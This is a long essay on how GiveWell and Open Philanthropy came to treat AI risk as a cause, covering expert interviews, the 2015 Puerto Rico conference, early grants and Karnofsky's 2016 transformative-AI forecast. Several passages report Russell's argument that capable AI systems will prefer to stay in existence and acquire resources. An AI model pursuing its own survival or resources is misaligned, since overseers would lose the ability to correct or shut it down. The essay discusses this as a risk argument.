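Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the least worried. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought computer viruses and privacy disputes were more serious problems, and that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. In his view, researchers had little incentive to build an AI that threatened society. He could imagine such a threat arising by accident in the very long run, and thought AI researchers should give "at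 least a little bit" of consideration to the question, which received little focused discussion at the time.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, already believed that the risks needed attention. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he gave mostly social reasons for his colleagues' silence. Some associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials, and some took talk of danger as an attack on their field. Most were busy with more immediate problems, and no international body spoke for the field. Researchers also had no technical framework for studying the question rigorously. Russell had run a workshop in the late 1990s called "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that most researchers did not want to focus on the long-term effects of major advances.

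This directly supported the idea that experts were silent because they had neglected the concern rather than refuted it, and it came from someone who knew the field well. But Russell shared the concern, and people who hold a minority view often think the majority has not considered it properly.

Russell also distinguished intelligent agents, which make decisions, from "theorem-provers", which only judge whether statements are true. He thought a superintelligent theorem-prover would be less dangerous, because most of the danger would depend on what people did with its answers. Karnofsky thought a similar distinction, between tools and agents, might explain the experts' lack of concern, but Russell was concerned even though he drew such a distinction himself.

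Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University gave a counterargument in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). He saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, though he did not rule it out. He said most intelligent systems could not run indefinitely because they ran out of memory. CALO, an assistant program he had worked on, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. This is a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion in the near future, but it is little evidence about whether powerful AI would be dangerous if it arrived more slowly.

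Dietterich also doubted that AI researchers were especially well suited to answer questions about safety. He compared them to the developers of jet propulsion, who may not have been able to tell whether people would use it to break speed records or build bombers.

The interviews support his comparison. Russell thought the economic incentives to improve AI were immense, while Dietterich saw much less incentive to automate what humans already did well, and Mitchell saw little incentive to build anything dangerous. They disagreed about economics and human behaviour, on which computer scientists have no special authority. Three hand-picked interviews could not reveal what most researchers thought, but they did show that three eminent researchers had no refutation in common.

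### The June 2014 post

In June 2014, Berger explained in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* which catastrophes GiveWell was most likely to work on. He was more worried about risks that people create than about natural ones, because humans have already survived natural risks for several hundred thousand years. If nature had a 10% chance of wiping them out every 10,000 years, they would have had only about a 4% chance of lasting 300,000 years (0.9³⁰). Humans have no comparably long record of surviving new technologies.

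Three risks stood out to him: biosecurity, geoengineering and, if further investigation supported it, AI. He thought the chance of extreme harm from such risks over the next 50 to 100 years was very hard to quantify but might be 1% or more, and philanthropists were paying them very little attention.

Berger ranked AI third and guessed that it would receive less money than the other two. He was inclined to defer to most experts, who did not seem to see powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. He hesitated because he had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers supporting their lack of concern. He suggested a funder could pay for one, which might be valuable even if it concluded that most researchers were right. It would also have been the most direct way to find out whether experts had a refutation.

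Karnofsky added a note that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. His staff were trying to learn whether the lack of activity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from a failure to act when action might well help. He guessed it was a failure to act, and hoped to make AI a priority if so. He was therefore leaning towards prioritising AI before Bostrom's book came out.

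He also wrote that the stakes were large enough to justify work on AI "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". This resembles the reasoning he had called Pascal's mugging, though a relatively low probability need not be tiny. He wanted to see full-time, reasonably well-funded efforts to work out what preparations were possible, with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, but he did not think any existed.

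### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Karnofsky felt that his view changed most dramatically after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* later in 2014. He had skimmed it before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, it attracted a lot of favourable attention, including from public figures.

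His friends in AI also gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. This is the best evidence he reported from that year, because people cannot have privately refuted an argument they have never heard. The failed prediction also matters, because if much the same argument did better when an Oxford philosopher made it, some of the earlier indifference was probably a reaction to MIRI and not to its reasoning. Recent progress in AI may also have made readers more receptive.

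Russell agreed publicly that there was a value alignment problem. In a discussion on the website Edge, which GiveWell quoted in its August 2015 report, he wrote that the main concern was a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, and that it did not need to be conscious or have evil intentions. He argued that the goals designers give it may not match human values, which are hard to define. He added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

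He explained how a small omission from a system's objective could be disastrous. If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values when this helps even slightly. For example, a system that runs a factory and is scored only on output has no reason to limit pollution. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the solution that scores best may be terrible for them.

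Russell had made similar points to GiveWell in February, before the book appeared, so his later agreement was less of a change than it looked and should not count as a second piece of evidence. But it let other researchers see that someone of his standing took the problem seriously.

GiveWell also looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, and approached senior computer scientists. It considered the replies to Bostrom on Edge representative of what it found, and mostly unconvincing. Like Russell, it thought many critics were attacking the wrong scenario, because they discussed conscious machines with negative emotions when the concern was a machine that faithfully pursued a badly specified goal.

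Failing to find good counterarguments is informative only if someone would have written them down. A researcher who thinks an idea is silly may spend only ten minutes on a rebuttal, so a poor rebuttal, like silence, may not mean that no good one exists. Some prominent researchers remained dismissive. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a press profile of Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then moved to the Chinese company Baidu. The profile's writer imagined Ng putting his face in his hands whenever Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking talked about AI wiping out humanity. Amodei, who took the risks seriously enough to advise Open Philanthropy on them, also worked at Baidu.

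### The Puerto Rico conference

GiveWell paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the subject. About 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy with Howie Lempel, a member of its staff.

The scientific organising committee included Russell, the three founders of DeepMind and the research directors of Google and Microsoft. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), most of the programme was about economics, law and how people might create human-level AI. One session asked whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom and Tallinn spoke at it, as did Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Yudkowsky was on the panel.

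The fourth speaker was Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel. In his slides for the session, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had designed many planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the perception, and now they could combine the two. Selman added that the success of deep learning had surprised the field, where many researchers had given up on neural networks.

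Selman's slides complicate Karnofsky's explanation. They describe experts who considered the question in 2009, judged that it wasn't urgent, and changed their minds because the technology improved. Their earlier silence was therefore partly a judgement about the pace of progress, and not just neglect. By 2015 that judgement looked out of date. Their change of mind is also evidence about AI, because they were responding to what machines could do. But Selman saw "no consensus" on what to do.

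The organisers had chosen the guests, so the guests' views could not show what an average researcher thought. Tallinn, who had been trying to persuade Karnofsky since 2011, helped pay for the event. Participants agreed not to share anyone's statements without permission. This let people speak freely about a subject many found embarrassing, but it means outsiders cannot check the private reports Karnofsky partly relied on.

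### What the open letter supported

The open letter from the conference appeared on 11 January with more than 70 signatures, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Thousands more signed it later. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

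People with very different views could therefore sign it. Dietterich signed, and so did Mitchell, a year after telling GiveWell that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for decades. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites him as considering the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI effectively zero.

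A longer document attached to the letter did discuss an intelligence explosion. In the passage GiveWell quoted, it repeated the AAAI panel's scepticism, then listed research on the subject as potentially valuable and mentioned MIRI's work. At most, the signatories were agreeing that the question deserved study.

Karnofsky thought the letter and reports from the conference had together falsified his guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments to Bostrom, though he did not treat the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. "Falsified" is too strong, because someone with a decisive argument against Bostrom could still sign a letter that also covered self-driving cars and unemployment. But many leading researchers had spent several days with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Karnofsky heard of no such argument from his colleagues who were there.

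In its August 2015 report, GiveWell drew an odder inference, finding cause for concern whether or not the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI. If they did, GiveWell saw this as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, their signing without a public disclaimer suggested that people in a good position to examine the question were failing to do so.

Some evidence, such as a detailed rebuttal from the signatories, would have counted against the risk. Experts' inattention does not make the danger more likely, though it does make extra research more valuable if the danger is real.

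### A second-tier priority

In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* called the conference "a major update". The letter had made it fairly clear that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks in AI and that useful research could begin now. GiveWell described the cause as highly important and worth investing in.

Even so, AI was only a second-tier priority, alongside geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that addressed several risks at once. Biosecurity came first, and was the only cause for which GiveWell was actively seeking a full-time specialist. GiveWell considered it the most threatening risk, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". AI ranked lower partly because few people worked on it, so there was less to fund, and partly because Musk had just promised $10 million for research and GiveWell did not know what would be left for another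 donor to do.

Karnofsky later said that he had come to believe in the cause partly because other people were starting to take it seriously, and that their attention might mean it was no longer neglected. His new reading of the experts removed an objection to funding AI safety but did not settle whether his money would make much difference.

The update also shows that Karnofsky's explanation changed over time. In March 2015 GiveWell was still citing "people with relevant expertise" who had recognised the risks. In 2016 he wrote that nobody clearly qualified as an expert on them, and that he knew of no one who had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. The 2015 account implies that he was still deferring to experts, who had changed their minds. The 2016 account implies that he had no experts to defer to and had to judge the arguments himself. The letter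 supports the 2015 account better, while the interviews, with their disagreements about incentives, support the 2016 one.

### The Future of Life Institute grant

The Future of Life Institute's competition for research grants was the first large test of whether there was anything to fund. The institute planned to pay for the grants with $6 million of Musk's donation. Nearly 300 teams applied, requesting almost $100 million in total. Lempel and Amodei read the first-round proposals and concluded that the institute would have to reject several promising ones.

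Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). This was about a sixth of the roughly $7 million that the Future of Life Institute announced for 37 projects on 1 July. Conn's *2015* (2015), the institute's review of its year, lists Musk and Open Philanthropy as the funders.

In about May, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it planned to give at least $1 million. It sent representatives to the final review meeting in late June, where it chose an amount that would cover every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. The money was especially useful because the institute had to spend Musk's gift at an even $2 million a year for three years, and could not use all of it if it funded projects lasting only one or two years.

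The winning projects included three on how AI systems could learn people's preferences by watching them, one by a MIRI researcher on superintelligent systems, and others on autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to know which kinds of research would matter. It valued the competition largely because it was the first to explicitly offer mainstream academics money for AI safety, and it wanted good applicants to come away willing to work on the subject in future.

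Dietterich had predicted in 2014 that grants would make academics more interested in safety, and the response supports that prediction. It is weaker evidence about what the applicants believed, because researchers apply for money on many subjects and much of this work would be useful even if nobody ever lost control of an AI. Some applicants from leading institutions also withdrew strong proposals between rounds, and deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and a demanding application process were partly to blame, but had not been able to ask the applicants why they withdrew.

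The grant page also disclosed many personal connections. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, and his successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

These ties matter for judging Karnofsky's evidence as well as the grant. Steinhardt had sat in on two of the 2014 interviews, signed the open letter and attended the conference for Open Philanthropy. Amodei advised on the cause and assessed the proposals. Both were well placed to know what machine-learning researchers thought, and their reports may have been accurate. But much of what Karnofsky heard came from a small group of acquaintances, so he had fewer independent sources than conversations.

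### Evidence about AI or about the people who study it?

From these conversations and events, Karnofsky mostly learned what the experts had read, what embarrassed them and what they would publicly endorse. Selman's slides are the main exception. This kind of evidence could show that Karnofsky had been wrong to assume a hidden refutation existed, but not how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. None of it addressed how much future people count.

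Researchers' own estimates are now easier to find. In 2023 Katja Grace, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analysed the 1,321 answers. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

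If the field had a decisive refutation, we would not expect a typical member to give a 5% chance of disaster. The very wide spread of answers also fits Karnofsky's claim that nobody has clear expertise on the question, since people who share a body of knowledge usually agree more closely than this. But the survey cannot show what researchers thought in 2015, because AI had advanced a great deal by 2023 and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had changed many researchers' expectations.

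A group's answers can depend as much on who is in it as on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to a nearly identical question from people who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. A slight change in wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but the comparison is a reason not to read too much into the mood of a conference like the one in Puerto Rico.

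In a 2025 survey, Field asked experts directly how much they knew about the arguments. The survey received only 111 responses from 1,090 invitations, and the respondents included some safety researchers whom Field recruited through a fellowship. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. Russell had described this idea on Edge in 2014: AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. A third knew as little about the alignment problem. Some may have known the ideas under other names, but these figures suggest that many experts had still not looked closely at the arguments ten years after the open letter.

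Field also found that the experts who knew least about these concepts were the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

The less concerned experts tended to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and to think people could always switch them off. Karnofsky had guessed in 2012 that many experts assumed something like this, and he may have been partly right. But those who held this view were less familiar with the arguments for the danger, so it looks more like a starting assumption than the considered refutation he had expected to find.

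## The 2016 estimate of when transformative AI might arrive

Once Karnofsky stopped assuming that experts had a hidden refutation, he needed his own view of how soon very powerful AI might exist. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he published on 6 May 2016, put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

Karnofsky's 2016 figure was close to the one Tallinn had given him for AGI in 2011. But Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI, a broader category than AGI, and by then he had spent a year investigating it.

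### Two definitions

Karnofsky asked of any cause whether it could produce something as significant as the biggest developments in history. He thought most causes could not, but that AI might. He therefore defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

He then gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

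- **Science.** AI systems can do everything that human scientists would need to do, without human help, to develop some other technology. That technology eventually gets wide credit as the main driver of a change on the scale of those revolutions.
- **Work.** AI systems can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or jobs earning more than half of the world's wages. They need no help and cost about as much as employing people.
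- **AI-centred technology.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar becomes so advanced that it is itself the main driver of such a change.

Karnofsky thought anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implied the other. He used the detailed one for his forecast.

Both definitions are looser than AGI or Bostrom's "superintelligence", which require a machine to match or beat people at nearly everything. An AI that greatly sped up a few important sciences could be transformative and still lack many human abilities. Some of the specialised systems that Karnofsky had expected in 2012 to arrive before AGI would therefore count as transformative AI. This made the event he was forecasting more likely, because it could happen in more ways. It also means that the 10% is not the probability of the all-powerful agent the Institute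 feared.

Some scholars adopted the term, according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but many people took it to mean something much milder. In a later note on the definition, Open Philanthropy attributed this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The organisation charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history, and the original industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the world wars did. In a footnote, it added that AI need not have had its full impact within the next few decades. Developments in that time might only "lock in" the impact, just as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810.

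### What he claimed

Karnofsky believed the probability of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and called this view moderately robust. He meant that he was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also yield an estimate of at least 10%. He was highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

These are minimums, so he was not saying that the chance was about 10%. Suppose "fairly confident" means 75% and "highly confident" means 97%. The two claims then guarantee an overall probability of only 7.7% (0.75 × 10% plus 0.22 × 1%). His overall estimate could reach 10% only if he thought that the ideal investigation might well produce a figure above 10%.

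Karnofsky wrote that without this view, AI would probably have remained a focus area, but a lower priority. He also said that the only defensible position was to be very uncertain about the date, and that trying to estimate it at all might be futile.

### Surveys and hardware trends

He began with the evidence he expected readers to find most useful, although he gave it little weight. Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, had reviewed existing forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Muehlhauser (2016) thought only one survey avoided the worst sampling problems. In that survey, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most cited living AI scientists when they expected such a system.

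| Probability that it exists | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

Either average implies at least a 10% chance that something harder to build than transformative AI would arrive within 20 years of 2016. But Karnofsky thought the scientists had answered off the top of their heads, without breaking the question into parts. People who like thinking about the subject might also be too optimistic about it. On the other hand, the scientists might have projected the past pace of research forward and overlooked how fast the field was growing. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion. Karnofsky could not tell which errors were larger.

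The most common way to extrapolate from hardware was to estimate how much computation a human brain does and work out when a computer that powerful would be affordable. One method implied that such computers already cost about $3 an hour, while others gave dates as late as 2087. Muehlhauser put very little weight on any of these methods, because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the main obstacle. Nobody could build a tiny robot that lived like a honeybee, for example, even though computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time.

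Muehlhauser's own 70% interval for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence ran from 10 to 120 years. If he split the other 30% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave it a 15% chance of arriving within ten years. Yet in the same review he confidently predicted that it would not arrive in that time. He did call his interval unstable, and the mismatch suggests that even a careful reviewer could learn little from this evidence.

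### Could a few general methods be enough?

Karnofsky gave more weight to an argument about how AI research might progress. He distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that perform them. Many people he talked to assumed that each function needed its own algorithm. If so, progress would require very many specialised insights, and no single discovery would help much.

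Others thought the brain might reuse a small set of algorithms with slight changes, and that AI could do the same. If so, a few discoveries could bring rapid progress on almost everything at once. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research fit either view. Most past progress in AI had come from specialised methods, but recent progress looked more general.

His evidence was a list compiled by Dewey, who chose results that had impressed academic researchers:

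- **Images.** In the ImageNet contest, programs choose labels for photographs, and an error means that the right label is not among a program's top five. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, when a trained human's was 5.1%.
- **Speech.** On a standard set of telephone conversations, error rates fell from about 24% to about 16% in 2011, when researchers switched to deep neural networks, and to about 8% by 2015.
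- **Go.** DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.
- **Atari.** A single design learned to play many video games at a roughly human level without special tuning for each.

The post's footnotes qualify these results. Open Philanthropy noted that image classifiers generally did badly on pictures unlike ImageNet's photographs, so they did not match human vision in general. DeepMind trained a separate copy of its Atari program for each game, and a single program that could play them all would have been far more impressive. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether AlphaGo's victory was surprising, given the money and hardware behind it.

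Karnofsky's argument rested more on the range of tasks than on any single score. One fairly simple approach, deep learning, was helping with images, speech, translation and games. He saw a "live possibility" that further work on it, with perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality, would let AI outperform people in enough fields to be transformative. The results could not show how likely this was, so he relied on his technical advisers for that.

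### The core open problems

He talked most with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah. Amodei and Olah were then researchers at Google Brain, where Olah worked on visualizing the inner workings of neural networks. All three were his friends, and he acknowledged that they were early in their careers and did not represent the whole field.

The three spent several months writing a document on "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. Three other early-career researchers joined them at a meeting in Open Philanthropy's offices and then helped revise the document. The group also discussed how researchers might solve each problem.

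To Karnofsky, the list of problems did not seem especially long, though the group might have missed many. He thought that some problems might share a solution and that better deep learning might solve many of them. He saw none that clearly needed decades of trial and error or new discoveries about the brain. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps and knew that slow experiments and regulators would delay some of them. Taken together, the group's estimates pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

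This was the most important evidence for his figure. It had a great advantage over the surveys, because the group had broken the question into parts and argued about them for months. But failing to name an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists, especially in a field whose hardest problems may appear only after researchers solve the current ones. Karnofsky had worried that survey respondents might be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the same worry applies to young researchers who had chosen to work on deep learning and then volunteered to plan its future.

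### "False alarms"

Some people told Karnofsky to discount all such forecasts heavily because AI researchers had often been wrong before. Muehlhauser also investigated this argument, by reading histories of the field and tracing famous predictions to their sources. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) found one main period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. In 1957, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

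Even in that period, predictions were less extreme than their reputation suggests. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. When researchers surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A second boom, in the early 1980s, focused mostly on commercial programs for narrow tasks.

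Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one false alarm but not a long series of them. He admitted that he and his colleagues might well have believed the over-optimistic forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. This concedes more than he made it sound, because it means clever, well-informed people using much the same approach could have gone badly wrong. Muehlhauser's review of timelines also gives the sceptics some support. The typical forecast seemed to have moved about a year later every year, which is what we would expect if people with no idea always say "a few decades".

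A related objection was that such an extreme claim needs extremely good evidence. Karnofsky accepted this up to a point, but replied that two comparable transitions had happened in the past 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300. Two events in 10,000 years is a rate of 0.4% per 20 years, and one in 300 years is nearly 7% per 20 years. The second rate is generous because the 300-year period begins at the event. Even so, history suggests a starting probability much closer to his figures of 1% and 10% than to one in a million, so the evidence from AI did not have to be overwhelming to support them.

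### Why he did not think it was Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky reminded readers that he had once accused supporters of AI safety work of Pascal's mugging. He still rejected the argument that a probability must be fairly high just because nobody can prove it is low. He gave four reasons for thinking that his estimate was different:

1. He and his colleagues had put great effort into the question and examined it from essentially every angle available to them.
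2. The investigation could have led him to a lower figure. He would have given one if the list of core problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had thought the chance was smaller.
3. He could tell a 10% chance from a smaller one. He gave no more than 5% to lab-grown meat competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a highly effective drug against many kinds of cancer, unless AI was the main reason for either.
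4. He thought it would take at least 6 to 12 months of further work, or new information, to bring his estimate below 10%.

The second reason is the most convincing, because Karnofsky named findings that would have changed his mind, whereas a mugger's argument works whatever the facts are. The fourth reason is weaker, since an estimate can be stable because it is well founded or because nobody can test it.

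He also came close to the reasoning he rejected. In his summary, he wrote that he could find no solid justification for a probability below 10%. But he had just said there was no solid basis for any estimate, and lacking a reason to go lower does not justify stopping at 10%. His argument depends on the advisers' view that a few breakthroughs might be enough. Without that view, he would have had little more than the surveys to support his estimate.

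The estimate also addresses only part of the original complaint about tiny probabilities, because it concerns the technology's arrival. A donor still needs to know how likely a catastrophe would then be and whether a grant could prevent it.

### How much could an outsider check?

Karnofsky said he did not expect the post to convince many people, because his view rested on a large number of undocumented conversations.

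| Part of the case | Weight in his estimate | What a reader in 2016 could check |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys and hardware trends | Little | Almost everything, from public sources |
| Recent progress in deep learning | More | The results themselves, though judging their importance took expertise |
| The possibility that a few general methods would be enough | More | Whether experts agreed that the question was open |
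| Discussions of core open problems | Most | Almost nothing |

The more important evidence was harder to check. When Karnofsky published the post, the group had not decided whether to release its document. He said that even the full list would not have helped most readers, because they could not have judged whether the problems were well chosen without building their own trusting relationships with AI researchers or becoming experts themselves. He had discussed his conclusions with a significant number of other researchers and saw few signs that they considered his views clearly unreasonable, but those conversations were confidential and often short.

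Readers could verify that a 10% chance was not absurd, but they had to take Karnofsky's word for the rest. That may be enough for a funder spending its own donors' money, but it would be a poor reason for anyone else to adopt the number.

### Open Philanthropy's later forecasts

Open Philanthropy spent the next several years trying to support the estimate with public analysis. Its best-known attempt was a 2020 report by its researcher Ajeya Cotra. She returned to the comparison between computers and brains, using it and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. She then projected when someone could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms. Her median date was around 2050.

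By 2021 Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, could cite several such sources. For the probability by 2036, he took about 20% from a newer survey of AI researchers, more than 10% from Cotra's report, and 8% from a report based only on how long people had been trying to build AI, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. His own estimates were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He still thought no field of experts specialised in the question, but outside reviewers could now criticise most of the work behind his answer.

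These forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with largely foreseeing the boom in spending on data centres. Her main mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms, the part she said she had researched least. She relied mostly on one paper about image classifiers and expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. Correcting the figures moves the median date in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model from 2043 to 2030.

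Growth in raw computing power accounted for slightly more than half of that progress, on a logarithmic scale. Open Philanthropy was right in 2016 that comparisons with the brain could not give a reliable date, but hardware deserved more attention than it got.

In December 2025, Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* started an online debate about Open Philanthropy's record. One participant, who had overseen the organisation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022 and so was almost certainly Karnofsky, now put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at over 50%, and "indeed by 2031 or so". Anthropic, which Amodei leads and Olah co-founded, has gone further, forecasting systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners across most fields by early 2027, though an AI company has commercial reasons to sound confident. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*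 examines this forecast.

### The definition in December 2026

Ten years into the forecast, AI has not fully met any of the three tests. It has come closest on science. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems.

AI can therefore solve very hard mathematical problems without human help. To pass Karnofsky's test, it would have to do everything scientists do to develop a technology, which also includes choosing questions, running experiments and recognising which results matter. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten article judged from measurements by the research group METR that AI was close to handling tasks that take a person a whole day. Developing a technology usually takes years, but the same article points out that people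 can often split long projects into shorter tasks.

No technology developed by AI has yet transformed the world either. But the test is whether the technology "ultimately" gets the credit, so people may realise only decades later that an AI system had passed.

AI is further from passing the test on work. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that AI had progressed faster than experts expected at writing text and code, but more slowly in robotics. Much of the world's work in 2016 was physical, such as farming, building and cleaning. Even in software, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) was still forecasting when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

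The test concerns what AI can do at a reasonable price, so job losses would be only indirect evidence that AI had passed it. The alternative version, which covers jobs earning half of all wages, may be passed first because office work tends to pay better than manual work.

Anthropic and the US government spent part of 2026 in court after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Such uses are no longer hypothetical, but they have not changed civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did.

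AI has not visibly met the rough definition either. Cotra made it measurable by noting that world economic growth rose about tenfold over the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1% to 1% a year. According to a passage quoted in the 2025 debate, a similar acceleration today would mean growth of 20% to 30% a year if people used AI wherever it was profitable. No such acceleration has happened. In May 2026, *A personal letter on transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026) still described the transformation as something that could come in the next few years. Rosenfeld is a deputy director at Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, so the organisation was not claiming that it had already happened.

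Even after transformative AI arrives, people may disagree about when it did. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* compares vague thresholds like AGI to the edge of a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below, but cannot say exactly when they walked into it. Karnofsky's definition is more precise than most, but much of the vagueness returns because it only requires the impact to be "locked in" by a certain date.

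### How good was the forecast?

The outcome in 2036 will be weak evidence about whether 10% was the right figure. Anyone who gave 10% should not be surprised if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, and if it has, "at least 10%" will have been true but overly cautious.

Suppose Karnofsky had put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at exactly 10% in 2016, spread evenly over that period. If he had since learned only that it had not yet arrived, he should now give about 5% for the remaining ten years. An estimate of over 50% implies odds at least 18 times higher. He must therefore have seen most of what has happened in AI since 2016 as evidence that the technology was coming soon.

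His reasons have also held up better than most forecasts of the time. He bet that a few general methods might achieve a lot, and language models built on deep learning now write, program and prove theorems. He had warned that the problem of unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labelled, could slow progress dramatically, but language models now do most of their learning in roughly this way.

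Yudkowsky complained that the number was too low and did harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, just as others start heading for the lifeboats. The former head of its AI work replied that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action", and that he had spent a lot of time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained.

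This is a persuasive defence of the grants, because a funder who takes a 10% chance seriously may do much the same things as one who expects the event. It is less persuasive about the effect on everyone else, who heard about the number but not the planning. Bolder estimates existed at the time. Another participant reported that in 2017 eight researchers at Bostrom's institute in Oxford had each drawn a curve of when they expected AGI, and that the median of their median dates was 2034.

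## The 2016 decision and the first grants

Karnofsky published his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 as background to the decision to prioritise AI risk. He announced that decision the same month in a companion post subtitled "The Philanthropic Opportunity".

### What Open Philanthropy decided

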